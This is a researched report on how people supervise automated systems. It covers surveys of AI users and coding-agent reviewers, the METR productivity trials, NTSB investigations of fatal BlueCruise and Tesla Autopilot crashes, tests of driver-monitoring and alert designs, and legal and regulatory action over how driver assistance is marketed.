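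Users had about half the odds of reporting critical thinking for each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale. For someone with a 59% chance of thinking critically about a task, one more point would correspond to a chance of about 42%. The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability.

People's general trust in AI had no detectable link with whether they reported thinking critically, once the researchers accounted for their confidence in the AI on the particular task. How much people enjoy AI in general may also fail to predict how carefully they check a given answer.

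The survey can't show that confidence caused people to think less. They may have been confident because the task was easy for the AI, in which case less thinking could be sensible. Participants also decided for themselves what counted as critical thinking, and the survey didn't measure how many mistakes they missed.

For five of the six mental activities in the survey, such as recalling facts or breaking down a problem, people reported less effort with AI about 70–80% of the time. For the sixth, evaluating and checking quality, they reported less effort 55% of the time. Lee and colleagues note that people might feel less effort because the AI supports their thinking, or because they are thinking less.

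When participants explained why they hadn't thought critically, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 considered the task trivial and 44 said they lacked time. Enjoyment was not among the main reasons. Participants may not have recognized it as a reason, but their answers give little support to the idea that enjoyment by itself reduces critical thinking.

### Developers' mixed feelings

Wu and colleagues cite a large Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did. In their own survey, most developers said agents reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding.

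Some people check less as they get used to the tools. A participant in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* recalled working "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier. But another participant was spending more time asking whether code was correct, secure and easy to maintain.

People can also check less because checking is unpleasant, even if they don't enjoy using the AI. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analyzes what practitioners say about reviewing, describes fatigue and a loss of motivation. Reviewers of AI-written code often have no author to ask why it works the way it does. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. Their approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, while approval of human-written code fell in the same projects. Habit could explain that rise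 whether or not reviewers enjoyed using the AI.

Developers can be satisfied with AI while their team's results get worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that most respondents to the 2025 DORA survey of software professionals felt AI had boosted their work. Records covering 22,000 developers showed individual gains continuing in 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster than those gains. More code probably means more bugs per developer, but it doesn't explain the rise in incidents per change. The records can't show whether the most satisfied developers reviewed code least carefully.

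### Feeling faster than the clock

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, compared developers' impressions with the time they actually took. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers, who work at METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task.

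The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but AI had actually increased it by 19%. Their own time logs contained the evidence against that belief. A missed error usually leaves no such record, which may be why programmers who overlooked silent defects remained so confident.

The finding of a slowdown is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no change, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because developers held back some of the tasks best suited to AI to avoid doing them without it. Between 30% and 50% said they had done this. One of the original developers hesitated to take part again because "I really like using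 AI!" Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

People still report much larger gains than these experiments measured. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard much faster than usual, but the dashboard might not be worth much. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

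The median participant also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of the tools' value, partly because employers receive much of the benefit, but the answer suggests that people are very attached to the tools.

The 2025 trial shows that experienced professionals can be wrong even about whether a tool saves them time, so enjoying a tool is poor evidence that it works well. The trial did not test whether people who liked AI more checked its work less. Newer tools may well deserve some of users' enthusiasm.

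### Enjoyment and checking in the same people

None of these surveys measured both how much people enjoy a system and how many of its errors they catch, so they don't show how strongly the two are related.

In interviews with 103 Tesla users, 73 mentioned a lighter workload and 46 mentioned complacency. Between 16 and 46 people must have mentioned both, and we would expect about 33 if the two were unrelated. Without the actual number, we can't tell whether a lighter workload makes complacency more common, less common or neither.

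A survey of 481 programmers, described in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), measured enjoyment of programming activities rather than of AI. For all five activities, people who enjoyed the activity less were more willing to hand it to AI, though the relationship was statistically significant for only four. Writing tests was among the activities programmers most wanted to delegate. Enjoyment could therefore weaken oversight indirectly if programmers keep the creative work and let an agent write both the code and the tests meant to catch its mistakes. But a programmer who delegates the tests may still read them carefully.

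### What self-reports miss

People can't report lapses they didn't notice. A driver who looks away while the car drifts and corrects itself may remember an uneventful trip. Others may notice a lapse but be too embarrassed to mention it, especially in a recorded interview.

Users' answers may be inconsistent. Among Super Cruise users, 38% said they groomed themselves at least sometimes with the system on, compared with 9% with it off. These answers imply that at least 29% did it more often with the system on, but only 11% said so when Mueller and colleagues asked directly.

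The results also depend on who takes part. Mueller and colleagues set out to survey regular users and excluded 256 owners who never or almost never used their system, about three for every seven people in the final sample. Some of those owners may have found the automation stressful or distrusted it, so the survey probably makes owners as a whole look more comfortable than they are. Nordhoff and colleagues recruited through online Tesla communities, which presumably attract enthusiasts.

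METR had the opposite problem. Its experiment required people to work without AI on about half of their tasks, so the developers who liked AI most were among the most likely to decline to take part. A study of enjoyment and oversight could lose the same people if it asked them to give up their AI tool. Researchers could avoid this by letting everyone keep the tool and varying only how they describe it.

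## Crash investigations and legal cases

About two weeks after the San Antonio crash, the driver told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road," according to the company's notes. His car's record of where he was looking contradicts that statement.

### The last five seconds in San Antonio

The NTSB recovered five seconds of data from the camera that tracks the driver's eyes. The distances in the table assume a constant speed of 74.7 mph, the Ford's speed at impact.

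| Driver looking at | For how long | Distance from the stopped Honda when the glance began |
|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds | 548 feet |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 394 feet |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds | 351 feet |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 175 feet |
| Central screen | 1.0 second | 131 feet |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 22 feet |

He looked at the road for a total of one second. One passage of the NTSB's report gives the total as no more than 0.4 seconds, but that is the length of his longest single glance. The screen was probably showing directions to a charging station.

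In a simulator study that the NTSB cites, drivers took an average of 1.5 to 2 seconds to respond to a hazard, depending on how long they had looked away. If the San Antonio driver had recognized the danger when he looked up at 394 feet, he would have had about two seconds left to brake or steer, but at 175 feet it was too late to do much.

People can recognize a hazard in less than half a second if they expect one. In one laboratory study the NTSB describes, half of the road scenes contained a hazard, and viewers judged 80% of scenes correctly after seeing them for about a quarter to half a second. In another, only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, and viewers who saw them for a similarly short time missed 57% of the hazards. A driver on a nearly empty highway at 9:48 p.m. has little reason to expect a parked car.

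The driver had earlier chances to see the Honda. The road was straight and lit, the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds, and at least some of its lights were probably on. Another driver, who reached the Honda 5 to 15 seconds earlier, changed lanes in time. The NTSB never learned why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment.

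### Why the car judged him attentive

Throughout those five seconds, Ford's driver monitoring system classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It issued an alert only after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could therefore spend 96% of the time looking away without getting an alert. At 75 mph, that driver would travel more than 500 feet between glances.

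The system alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time because he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He seems to have looked up after each alert and then gone back to the screen.

Euro NCAP, a European car safety program, gives its top ratings only to cars with stricter driver monitoring. The program expects an alert when separate glances away from the road total 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and the count restarts only after the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds. By the NTSB's estimate, the San Antonio driver would have exceeded that limit. He had already received two alerts, so another might not have saved him.

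In the last five seconds before the crash, each of the driver's glances at the screen was shorter than the 2-second maximum that US guidelines recommend for looking at a device in a car. The danger came from how little he looked at the road between glances, which Ford's system did not measure.

### The Philadelphia crash

The Philadelphia crash exposed a different flaw in the same system. The driver, a 23-year-old woman, hit two stopped cars on Interstate 95 at 3:16 a.m. One had broken down, and the driver of the other had stopped to help. The drivers of both stopped cars died.

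The monitoring system recorded the driver as looking through the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact and rated her as attentive with high confidence. It also saved one picture, taken two seconds before impact, which shows her facing forward with her eyes open and holding a dark rectangular object in her left hand at the top of the steering wheel.

The NTSB thinks the object was probably a phone. To test whether the system would have detected it, investigators had a man sit in another Mach-E in her posture and look at a phone held in the same place. The system consistently classified him as looking through the windshield. Its camera sits on the steering column and can't see anything between the top of the wheel and the glass.

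This crash is less informative about automation than the one in San Antonio because so much else was wrong. The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per deciliter, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and she had also used cannabis at some point. At 72 mph, she could have seen the stopped cars for about 5 seconds at most. At the work zone's limit of 45 mph, she would have had nearly 8. Another car swerved around the stopped cars just ahead of her and may have hidden them for part of that time. The NTSB still concluded that she had an adequate opportunity to notice them and begin to avoid them, based mainly on what an attentive driver could have done at the speed limit.

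Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, but investigators never obtained the phone itself, so they couldn't check whether she was using an app.

She told the police that the car was in "auto drive" mode, but Ford has no feature by that name. She may have believed that the car could drive itself, or she may have forgotten the name BlueCruise after a serious crash.

### What the NTSB means by overreliance

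In its synopsis, the NTSB attributes both drivers' distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. For the San Antonio crash, it lists the system's failure to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing causes. For the Philadelphia crash, it names the driver's impairment and distraction as causes, and lists her speed and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run without the feature that adjusts its speed to the posted limit as contributing causes. The agency does not mention the monitoring system in either statement of cause, though it criticizes that system at length elsewhere.

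The term "overreliance" does not establish that BlueCruise changed the driver's behavior. The NTSB defines overreliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or using it in situations it wasn't designed for. That definition covers anyone who studies a map while BlueCruise steers, even someone who would have studied it for just as long while steering by hand. Few people could steer by hand at 75 mph while looking at the road for only one second in five, so BlueCruise very likely made the driver's behavior easier. But there is no record of how he used his navigation screen when he was driving manually.

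The San Antonio driver seems to have understood his job. The NTSB concluded that he knew how BlueCruise worked, based on his conversation with Ford and the fact that he had bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. He may still have misjudged how likely it was to miss a parked car. According to the owner's manual, the emergency braking could detect stationary vehicles at any speed the car could reach, although it might perform worse at night.

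His case also shows that drivers can rely too much on a system with a modest name. Ford's system is called BlueCruise, and in the survey by Abraham and colleagues, drivers expected less automation from systems with "Cruise" in their names. The crash doesn't show whether a grander name would have led him to look away more. The NTSB's report barely discusses promotion, noting only that marketing "may also contribute to driver misperceptions about system capabilities."

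### Recommendations and Ford's explanation

The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. It made six new recommendations in March 2026:

- **Ford** should make its monitoring system add up short glances away, recognize a phone held in front of the road, and give alerts sooner. It should also keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and limit how far drivers can set the speed above the posted limit.
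- **NHTSA**, the US regulator of vehicle safety, should require similar monitoring in every new Level 2 car. It should also require these cars to record what the automation was doing and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.
- **The Department of Transportation** should publish guidelines for designing Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds and ways of keeping drivers involved.

None of the six concerns names or advertising. Announcing them, NTSB (2026) quoted Homendy as warning against a "hands off" approach to hands-free driving.

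Ford told investigators that its braking was a compromise between missing real obstacles and braking for false ones, and it considers its balance consistent with the rest of the industry. That compromise explains why the car didn't stop, but it doesn't justify a driver monitor that a 0.2-second glance could satisfy.

The NTSB also gave Ford some credit. BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on Ford-approved highways, and it tracks drivers' eyes, which the steering sensors in many earlier systems could not do. The flaws were in one of the better products on the market, since IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* had both rated BlueCruise favorably compared with competitors' systems.

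### Earlier crashes with Autopilot

The NTSB blamed overreliance for three fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. In Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla drove into a truck crossing the highway. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. In Mountain View, California, in 2018, a Tesla steered into a highway barrier while its driver was playing a game on his phone. He had complained to his family that Autopilot had steered toward the same barrier before. In Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, a driver switched Autopilot on about ten seconds before his car hit another crossing truck. In each case, the agency also criticized Tesla for letting drivers stop paying attention, but it did not list the name "Autopilot" as a probable cause.

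The Mountain View driver knew about the exact fault that killed him, but this evidently did not keep him watching the road where the fault occurred. His case suggests that better information would not solve the problem.

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find a better way of checking drivers' attention than measuring force on the steering wheel. The agency considers every response except Tesla's acceptable.

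### Drivers who appear to be asleep

Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News identified 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress, asked the Transportation Secretary whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera covered or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats to defeat it.

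If even a few of the videos are genuine, Tesla's monitoring sometimes fails to stop people from sleeping. The videos can't show how often this happens, because someone has to notice a sleeping driver, film him and post the video, and some people may pretend to be asleep for attention. A rise in videos could reflect more Teslas on the road or more people looking out for sleeping drivers.

These cases also don't show why anyone fell asleep. One driver may have thought the car could drive itself, while another may have meant to stay awake but set out on a longer trip than he could handle. A more modest name might help the first driver but would probably do little for the second. Tesla says both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving require a "fully attentive" driver.

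### What regulators are investigating

By September 2026, according to Claims Journal, NHTSA had two large investigations into Full Self-Driving:

| Investigation | Cars covered | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Opened October 2025 | 2.9 million | More than 50 reports of traffic violations, and a series of crashes |
| Escalated March 2026 | 3.2 million | The system may not detect problems, or warn the driver, when visibility is poor |

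Both mostly concern what the car does rather than whether its driver is watching. They still matter for supervision, because a car that doesn't detect that its camera is blinded can't alert the driver to take over. NHTSA addressed driver attention more directly in 2023, when Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles to improve how Autopilot monitors it.

NHTSA also investigates individual crashes. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reports 46 special investigations over a decade into crashes of Teslas using driver assistance or self-driving technology. More than a dozen of those crashes were fatal.

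Crash counts are a poor way to compare companies because the reports behind them are too uneven. Ford told NHTSA of 35 crashes involving its Level 2 systems between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. It learned of the San Antonio crash only because the driver wrote about it on an owners' forum that Ford's staff monitor, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. A company whose cars report crashes automatically would probably report more of them, even if its cars were just as safe.

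The counts also leave out every crash that a driver prevented. Suppose drivers using BlueCruise notice 999 of every 1,000 stopped cars in time. Investigators will study only the one crash, and they will find an inattentive driver. To judge whether people supervise badly, they would also need to know about the other 999 cases and how often drivers without BlueCruise fail to notice a stopped car in time.

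### A crash the first reports could not explain

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told officers that he had been using the car's automated driving technology. Three days later, ABC News reported that the technology's role in the crash, if any, was unclear.

NTSB's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirms from the car's data that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). Police arrested him for manslaughter on July 1.

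Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy had already given much the same explanation on X, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June. The NTSB's confirmation was important because Tesla had an interest in blaming the driver.

The driver truthfully said he was using the system, but his statement could have misled anyone who took it as an explanation of the crash. A simple count of deaths with Full Self-Driving engaged would include this one. The pedal data can't show why he pressed the accelerator, and he might have mistaken it for the brake. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released these findings in July.

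### The Benavides verdict

A court may still hold a carmaker liable for a crash when the driver was pressing the accelerator. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His foot was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The car ran through a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend.

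In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the blame to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla. It set Tesla's share of the compensation at about $43 million and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee had admitted fault but testified that he trusted the car to brake if something was in the way.

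The verdict is limited evidence about the effect of the name "Autopilot." The jury found that the system's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. Lawyers for the victims also told jurors that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had oversold the system, but the judge had dismissed a separate claim of negligent misrepresentation before the trial. The jurors therefore never had to decide whether the name misled McGee, or whether he would have left the phone on the floor if Tesla had used a different one.

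In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal.

### California's case against the names

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It made the same accusation about a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed for trips needing no action from the person in the driver's seat.

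Tesla replied that it told customers on its website and in its manuals to supervise the car. It also argued that the department had known about the names for years without objecting.

An administrative judge ruled for the department and proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. In December 2025, the department adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to sell cars in California, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the licenses. Tesla has sued to overturn the finding.

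The department had to show that the marketing could mislead people, but not that it had made anyone drive less carefully. The surveys of what drivers infer from the systems' names are good evidence in such a case.

### Do warnings answer the charge?

Carmakers' main defense is that they tell drivers to pay attention. Ford's manual has instructions to keep their eyes on the road, and Tesla's cars display reminders while the system is on.

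Juries have sometimes sided with the manufacturer. In 2023, a Los Angeles jury found for Tesla in a lawsuit brought by Justine Hsu, whose car had swerved into a curb while on Autopilot. Jurors told Reuters afterward that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car could not drive itself.

The defense is partly reasonable. A driver who has read a clear instruction and ignores it bears much of the responsibility, and a company can't supervise every driver in person. But a company can undermine its own instruction. In 2024, NHTSA told Tesla that some of its social media posts, which showed people using Full Self-Driving without supervising it, conflicted with the company's message that drivers must stay in control.

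The party to blame for a crash may not be the one able to prevent the next. A court can decide that a warning was adequate even if most drivers will eventually stop following it. The NTSB considers instructions and warnings of limited use against disengagement, and prefers systems designed to keep the driver involved, such as steering shared between the driver and the car, which lets the driver feel when the car isn't perfectly centered.

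### Tesla's changes of name

Tesla has gradually made its names more modest. In 2024, "Full Self-Driving Beta" became "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In China, it dropped "Full Self-Driving" from the product's name in 2025 and now calls it something closer to "Intelligent Assisted Driving". In January 2026, it stopped offering Autopilot as a standard feature on new cars in the United States and Canada.

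Comparing how much drivers watched the road before and after these changes wouldn't show whether the changes helped, because Tesla was also changing how well the software drove and how it monitored drivers. If drivers became less attentive after "(Supervised)" appeared, the word might have had no effect, or it might have made them more attentive while a smoother ride reduced their attention by more.

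Some of the videos of sleeping drivers date from 2026, more than a year after the word became part of the name. They show that the word doesn't keep every driver awake, but not whether more drivers would have fallen asleep without it.

### Rules on describing driver assistance

Several governments now restrict how companies may describe these systems.

| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Companies may not name or market a Level 2 feature in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car is autonomous | In force since 2023 |
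| China | Officials told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving" | Instruction given in April 2025; draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 published that September |
| United Kingdom | The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates offenses for marketing that could make people think an ordinary car can drive itself | Government consulted in 2025 on which terms to restrict; it plans to have the Act fully in force in late 2027 |
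| Countries applying UN Regulation 171 | Manufacturers may not describe a driver assistance system in a way that misleads customers about its abilities, limits or level of automation | In force since September 2024 |

China acted a few weeks after three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been driving on a highway with driver assistance on. The United States does not apply UN regulations and has no federal equivalent, so a name that is illegal in California may be legal in Texas.

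With Britain's list of restricted terms, companies know in advance what they can't say, but they can easily get around the list with a new word. The UN and Californian rules cover any misleading description. However, someone has to prove that a description misleads, which took California more than three years in Tesla's case.

All of these rules address false beliefs about what a car can do. A company could comply with them all and still promise that its system makes driving effortless, as long as it did not suggest that the car could drive itself. Volvo's manual for Pilot Assist, which emphasizes relaxing trips, already comes close to making that promise.

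## Tests of designs that keep drivers attentive

Advertising rules can correct what drivers believe about a car, but the Mountain View driver already knew that his Tesla had steered toward the barrier where he later died. Carmakers and safety bodies have therefore tried changing the car as well as its description. The most direct designs measure whether drivers are paying attention and alert them if they aren't. Others keep the driver involved in steering, restrict where the system works, or teach drivers the system's limits.

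### Wheel sensors and cameras

A sensor that measures turning force on the steering wheel can't detect whether a driver with one hand on the wheel is watching the road or a phone. It also triggers false alerts when the driver holds the wheel too lightly. Tesla drivers had to apply enough force to register, but not enough to switch Autopilot off, and one user interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it "very hard to sometimes not accidentally disengage Autopilot".

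A camera that tracks the driver's gaze can detect someone looking down at their lap, but it may miss that their hands are full. Ford's camera also missed a phone held up in the driver's view of the road.

*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports IIHS tests of 14 systems from nine carmakers. Engineers blocked the camera, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. In cars that allow hands-free driving, they also held a phone-sized foam block. No system responded correctly every time. Ford's two came closest, alerting the driver immediately when the engineers covered the camera or the driver's face, but they didn't detect that the driver's hands were busy. BMW's detected hands off the wheel but not a covered camera, and the Mercedes had no driver camera.

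BlueCruise therefore shared the best monitoring score with Ford's other system, even though it had classified both drivers as attentive just before the fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The IIHS checks involved sustained inattention, whereas the San Antonio driver kept glancing up.

### Alerts that escalate

Most systems start with a message on the dashboard. If the driver doesn't respond, they may add a sound, then a vibration or a pulse of the brakes. Some eventually slow the car and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

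To meet all of IIHS's requirements, a system must give two kinds of alert, such as visible and audible, within 10 seconds. It must add a third kind or begin slowing the car within 20 seconds, and begin slowing within 35 seconds in any case. It should also call for help and prevent the driver from restarting the automation. Lexus's Teammate gave its first alerts after 4 seconds and began slowing the car after 16. Seven systems had not given two kinds of alert after 15 seconds, and three never took emergency action.

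At 75 mph, a car travels 1,100 feet in 10 seconds and almost three-quarters of a mile in 35. These procedures could save a driver who has fallen asleep on a clear road, but they are too slow to help someone who looks down for five seconds as a stopped car comes into view.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, a study by Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars, measured how reminders affect where drivers look. All 106 participants worked for Volvo, though not on automation. Each spent half an hour supervising an SUV as it followed a robot-controlled car at up to 43 mph on an otherwise empty test track in Sweden. Special software steered the SUV and kept its distance from the car almost perfectly.

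The first 30 drivers got no reminders. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a time. One spent nearly 40 seconds looking at the middle of the steering wheel, and another fell asleep.

The next 16 drivers got a reminder if they looked away for 3.4 seconds, or if they spent most of a 12-second period looking away. If they ignored it, the car showed a red icon and slowed gently. None of these drivers looked away for more than 8 seconds. For the median driver, the share of glances away that lasted more than 2 seconds fell from 11.3% to 7.0%.

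The share of time drivers spent watching the road changed much less, from 79% without reminders to 82% with them, because they looked away more often but more briefly. Shortening these looks is still useful, since other research links long looks away to crashes.

Some of the improvement may have come from how the car was described rather than from the reminders. The first group's instructions called it "a self-driving car" that could handle the whole route, though they also asked drivers to supervise it. The second group read a two-page manual that called the car "supervised" and explained its limitations. In addition, a researcher triggered the reminders by hand while watching video of the driver's face, and a camera in an ordinary car might be less accurate.

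There is less evidence that lockouts improve attention. About 40% of the Autopilot and Super Cruise owners in IIHS's earlier survey had been locked out, according to CBT News. In the month-long Tesla study, one driver had most of the lockouts, so they evidently didn't change that person's behavior.

### Adding up short glances

The table compares two limits on how long drivers can look away from the road. BlueCruise used a five-second timer that restarted after any glance at the road. Euro NCAP's limit is 10 seconds of looking away in any 30-second period, and it restarts only after the driver looks at the road for 2 seconds. Each of the four drivers keeps repeating the same pattern.

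| Driver's pattern | Time looking away | Alert after 5 continuous seconds | Alert after 10 seconds in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds away, 6 on the road | 50% | After 5 seconds | Never |
| 3 seconds away, 0.5 on the road | 86% | Never | After 11.5 seconds |
| 3 seconds away, 2 on the road | 60% | Never | Never |
| 1 second away, 1.9 on the road | 34% | Never | After about 27 seconds |

The second driver behaves much like the one in San Antonio, and only the longer count detects that behavior. But the first driver shows why a car also needs a limit on the length of a single glance.

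Drivers could learn to satisfy the longer count too, as the third driver does, but they would have to look at the road for two seconds at a time, which is about long enough to respond to a hazard. The fourth driver might just be checking the mirrors regularly, in which case a system that doesn't recognize mirror checks would alert that driver unnecessarily.

Victor and colleagues used both kinds of rule together and did not test them separately, so the case for adding up glances rests on this kind of reasoning and on crash records, not on a measured improvement in attention.

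### Letting the driver steer too

Some lane-centering systems stay on when the driver steers within the lane, for instance to give a truck more room. Drivers can feel the car's small corrections through the wheel and add their own. Other systems switch off when the driver steers. One argument for switching off is that it prevents confusion over whether the driver or the car is steering. But it also gives drivers a reason not to steer.

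In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed shared steering at the time, while Tesla's and GM's did not. Owners watched videos of their own brand's system driving on an empty highway, passing a pickup and trailer that were close to the lane line, and passing the same pickup after it had swerved in and out of its lane. They then said what they would do with their hands.

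IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports as its main result that owners with shared steering were 40–48% less likely to keep their hands off the wheel. These are relative differences between small percentages. When passing the pickup that hugged the line, about 9% of Tesla and GM owners would have had no hands on the wheel, compared with 5 or 6% of Ford and Nissan owners, who had shared steering. When the pickup had been swerving, the figures were about 10% and 5%. The groups did not differ significantly on the empty road.

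Owners with shared steering were also 26–36% more likely, depending on the video, to say they would steer toward one side of the lane. Differences in hands-free capability can't easily explain the result, because each pair of brands included one system that allows hands-free driving and one that doesn't.

But people chose which car to buy, and those who like to steer may have preferred certain brands. Most owners in all four groups, including Tesla and GM owners, also believed that their system stayed on while they steered. If shared steering influenced their answers, it probably did so through the feel of the wheel rather than what they knew about the design.

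The survey measured intentions, not how drivers used their hands on the road or how quickly they responded to a hazard. Only 13–18% of each group said they preferred to take part in steering, while about two-thirds or more preferred to let the system handle things.

### Limits on speed and place

A speed limit gives an inattentive driver more time, even if it doesn't make anyone more attentive. At the posted limit, the driver in Philadelphia would have had almost three more seconds to see the stopped cars. The NTSB also concluded that at a lower speed, her Ford would have been more likely to warn her sooner or reduce the impact.

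IIHS requires a system to be unusable above 80 mph to earn its top rating. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened at lower speeds, so that limit would not have affected them. Tying the car's speed to the posted limit would have made more difference in the Philadelphia crash.

Restricting a system to approved highways should prevent some errors, because the car faces fewer junctions and pedestrians. But it could also make supervision harder, because drivers who see fewer errors have more reason to relax. The most distracted group in the Volvo study drove most on roads that suited the system.

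### Training people about a specific danger

For their third experiment, Victor and colleagues gave 60 drivers about half an hour of training, usually between a day and two weeks before the drive. The trainers said the car could not detect objects on the road and that drivers would need to brake or steer around them. All the drivers also got reminders to watch the road, and half got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

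After half an hour of driving, the car in front swerved to reveal a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. Drivers could also see the object briefly earlier, from a crest more than ten seconds before they reached it. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning. The table includes the 16 drivers from the second experiment, who had read the manual but not attended the training.

| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
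|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on road | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes on road | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on road | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Car | 5 of 15 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The crash rate was 27% among drivers who had the training and 31% among those who had only read the manual. Among the trained drivers, it was 30% with hands-on reminders and 23% without them. The groups were small, so the results are compatible with anything from hands-on reminders lowering the crash rate by about 16 percentage points to raising it by about 29.

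Seeing the car make a mistake didn't reliably prepare drivers either. In the second experiment, the car drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before the garbage bag appeared. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and five later hit the bag.

### Seeing the obstacle and waiting for the car

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) examined video of the same 76 drivers to see when each reacted. All but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Yet about a third of those who crashed never touched the steering wheel, and none of them braked.

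Afterward, drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. The table compares those who reported high and low trust.

| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time before the obstacle: first sign of surprise | 7.6 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| Median time before the obstacle: began steering | 1.1 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Crashed | 21 | 0 |

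The two groups noticed something unusual at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers steered later, so a driver can be looking at the road without being ready to respond. Someone driving manually who sees a bag in the lane knows they have to steer around it. Someone supervising automation also has to predict what the car will do, and may wait too long if they expect it to act. A camera would have correctly classified one driver who hit the bag as attentive, but that driver said, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag."

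Holding the wheel didn't solve this problem. The median driver with hands-on reminders began steering 1.3 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.6 seconds for the median driver without them, and the difference was not significant. Hands on the wheel may help more when the car steers wrongly. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment that required drivers to hold the wheel if they ignored visual reminders. This requirement led to more successful responses when the car drifted out of its lane without warning.

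The trust ratings are less convincing than the reaction times because people gave them after the event. Drivers who had just hit a bag had an obvious reason to say they trusted the car, while those who had avoided it might have remembered being more suspicious than they were. Some participants also assumed that a collision in a controlled test wouldn't be dangerous, so fewer people might wait to intervene on a real highway.

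How attentive drivers had been earlier still mattered. In a related analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues describe, 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid relatively little attention to the road in the preceding half hour. Slow responses to reminders were another warning sign. A car could monitor both, but only 21 people crashed, so researchers would need to confirm these patterns with new drivers.

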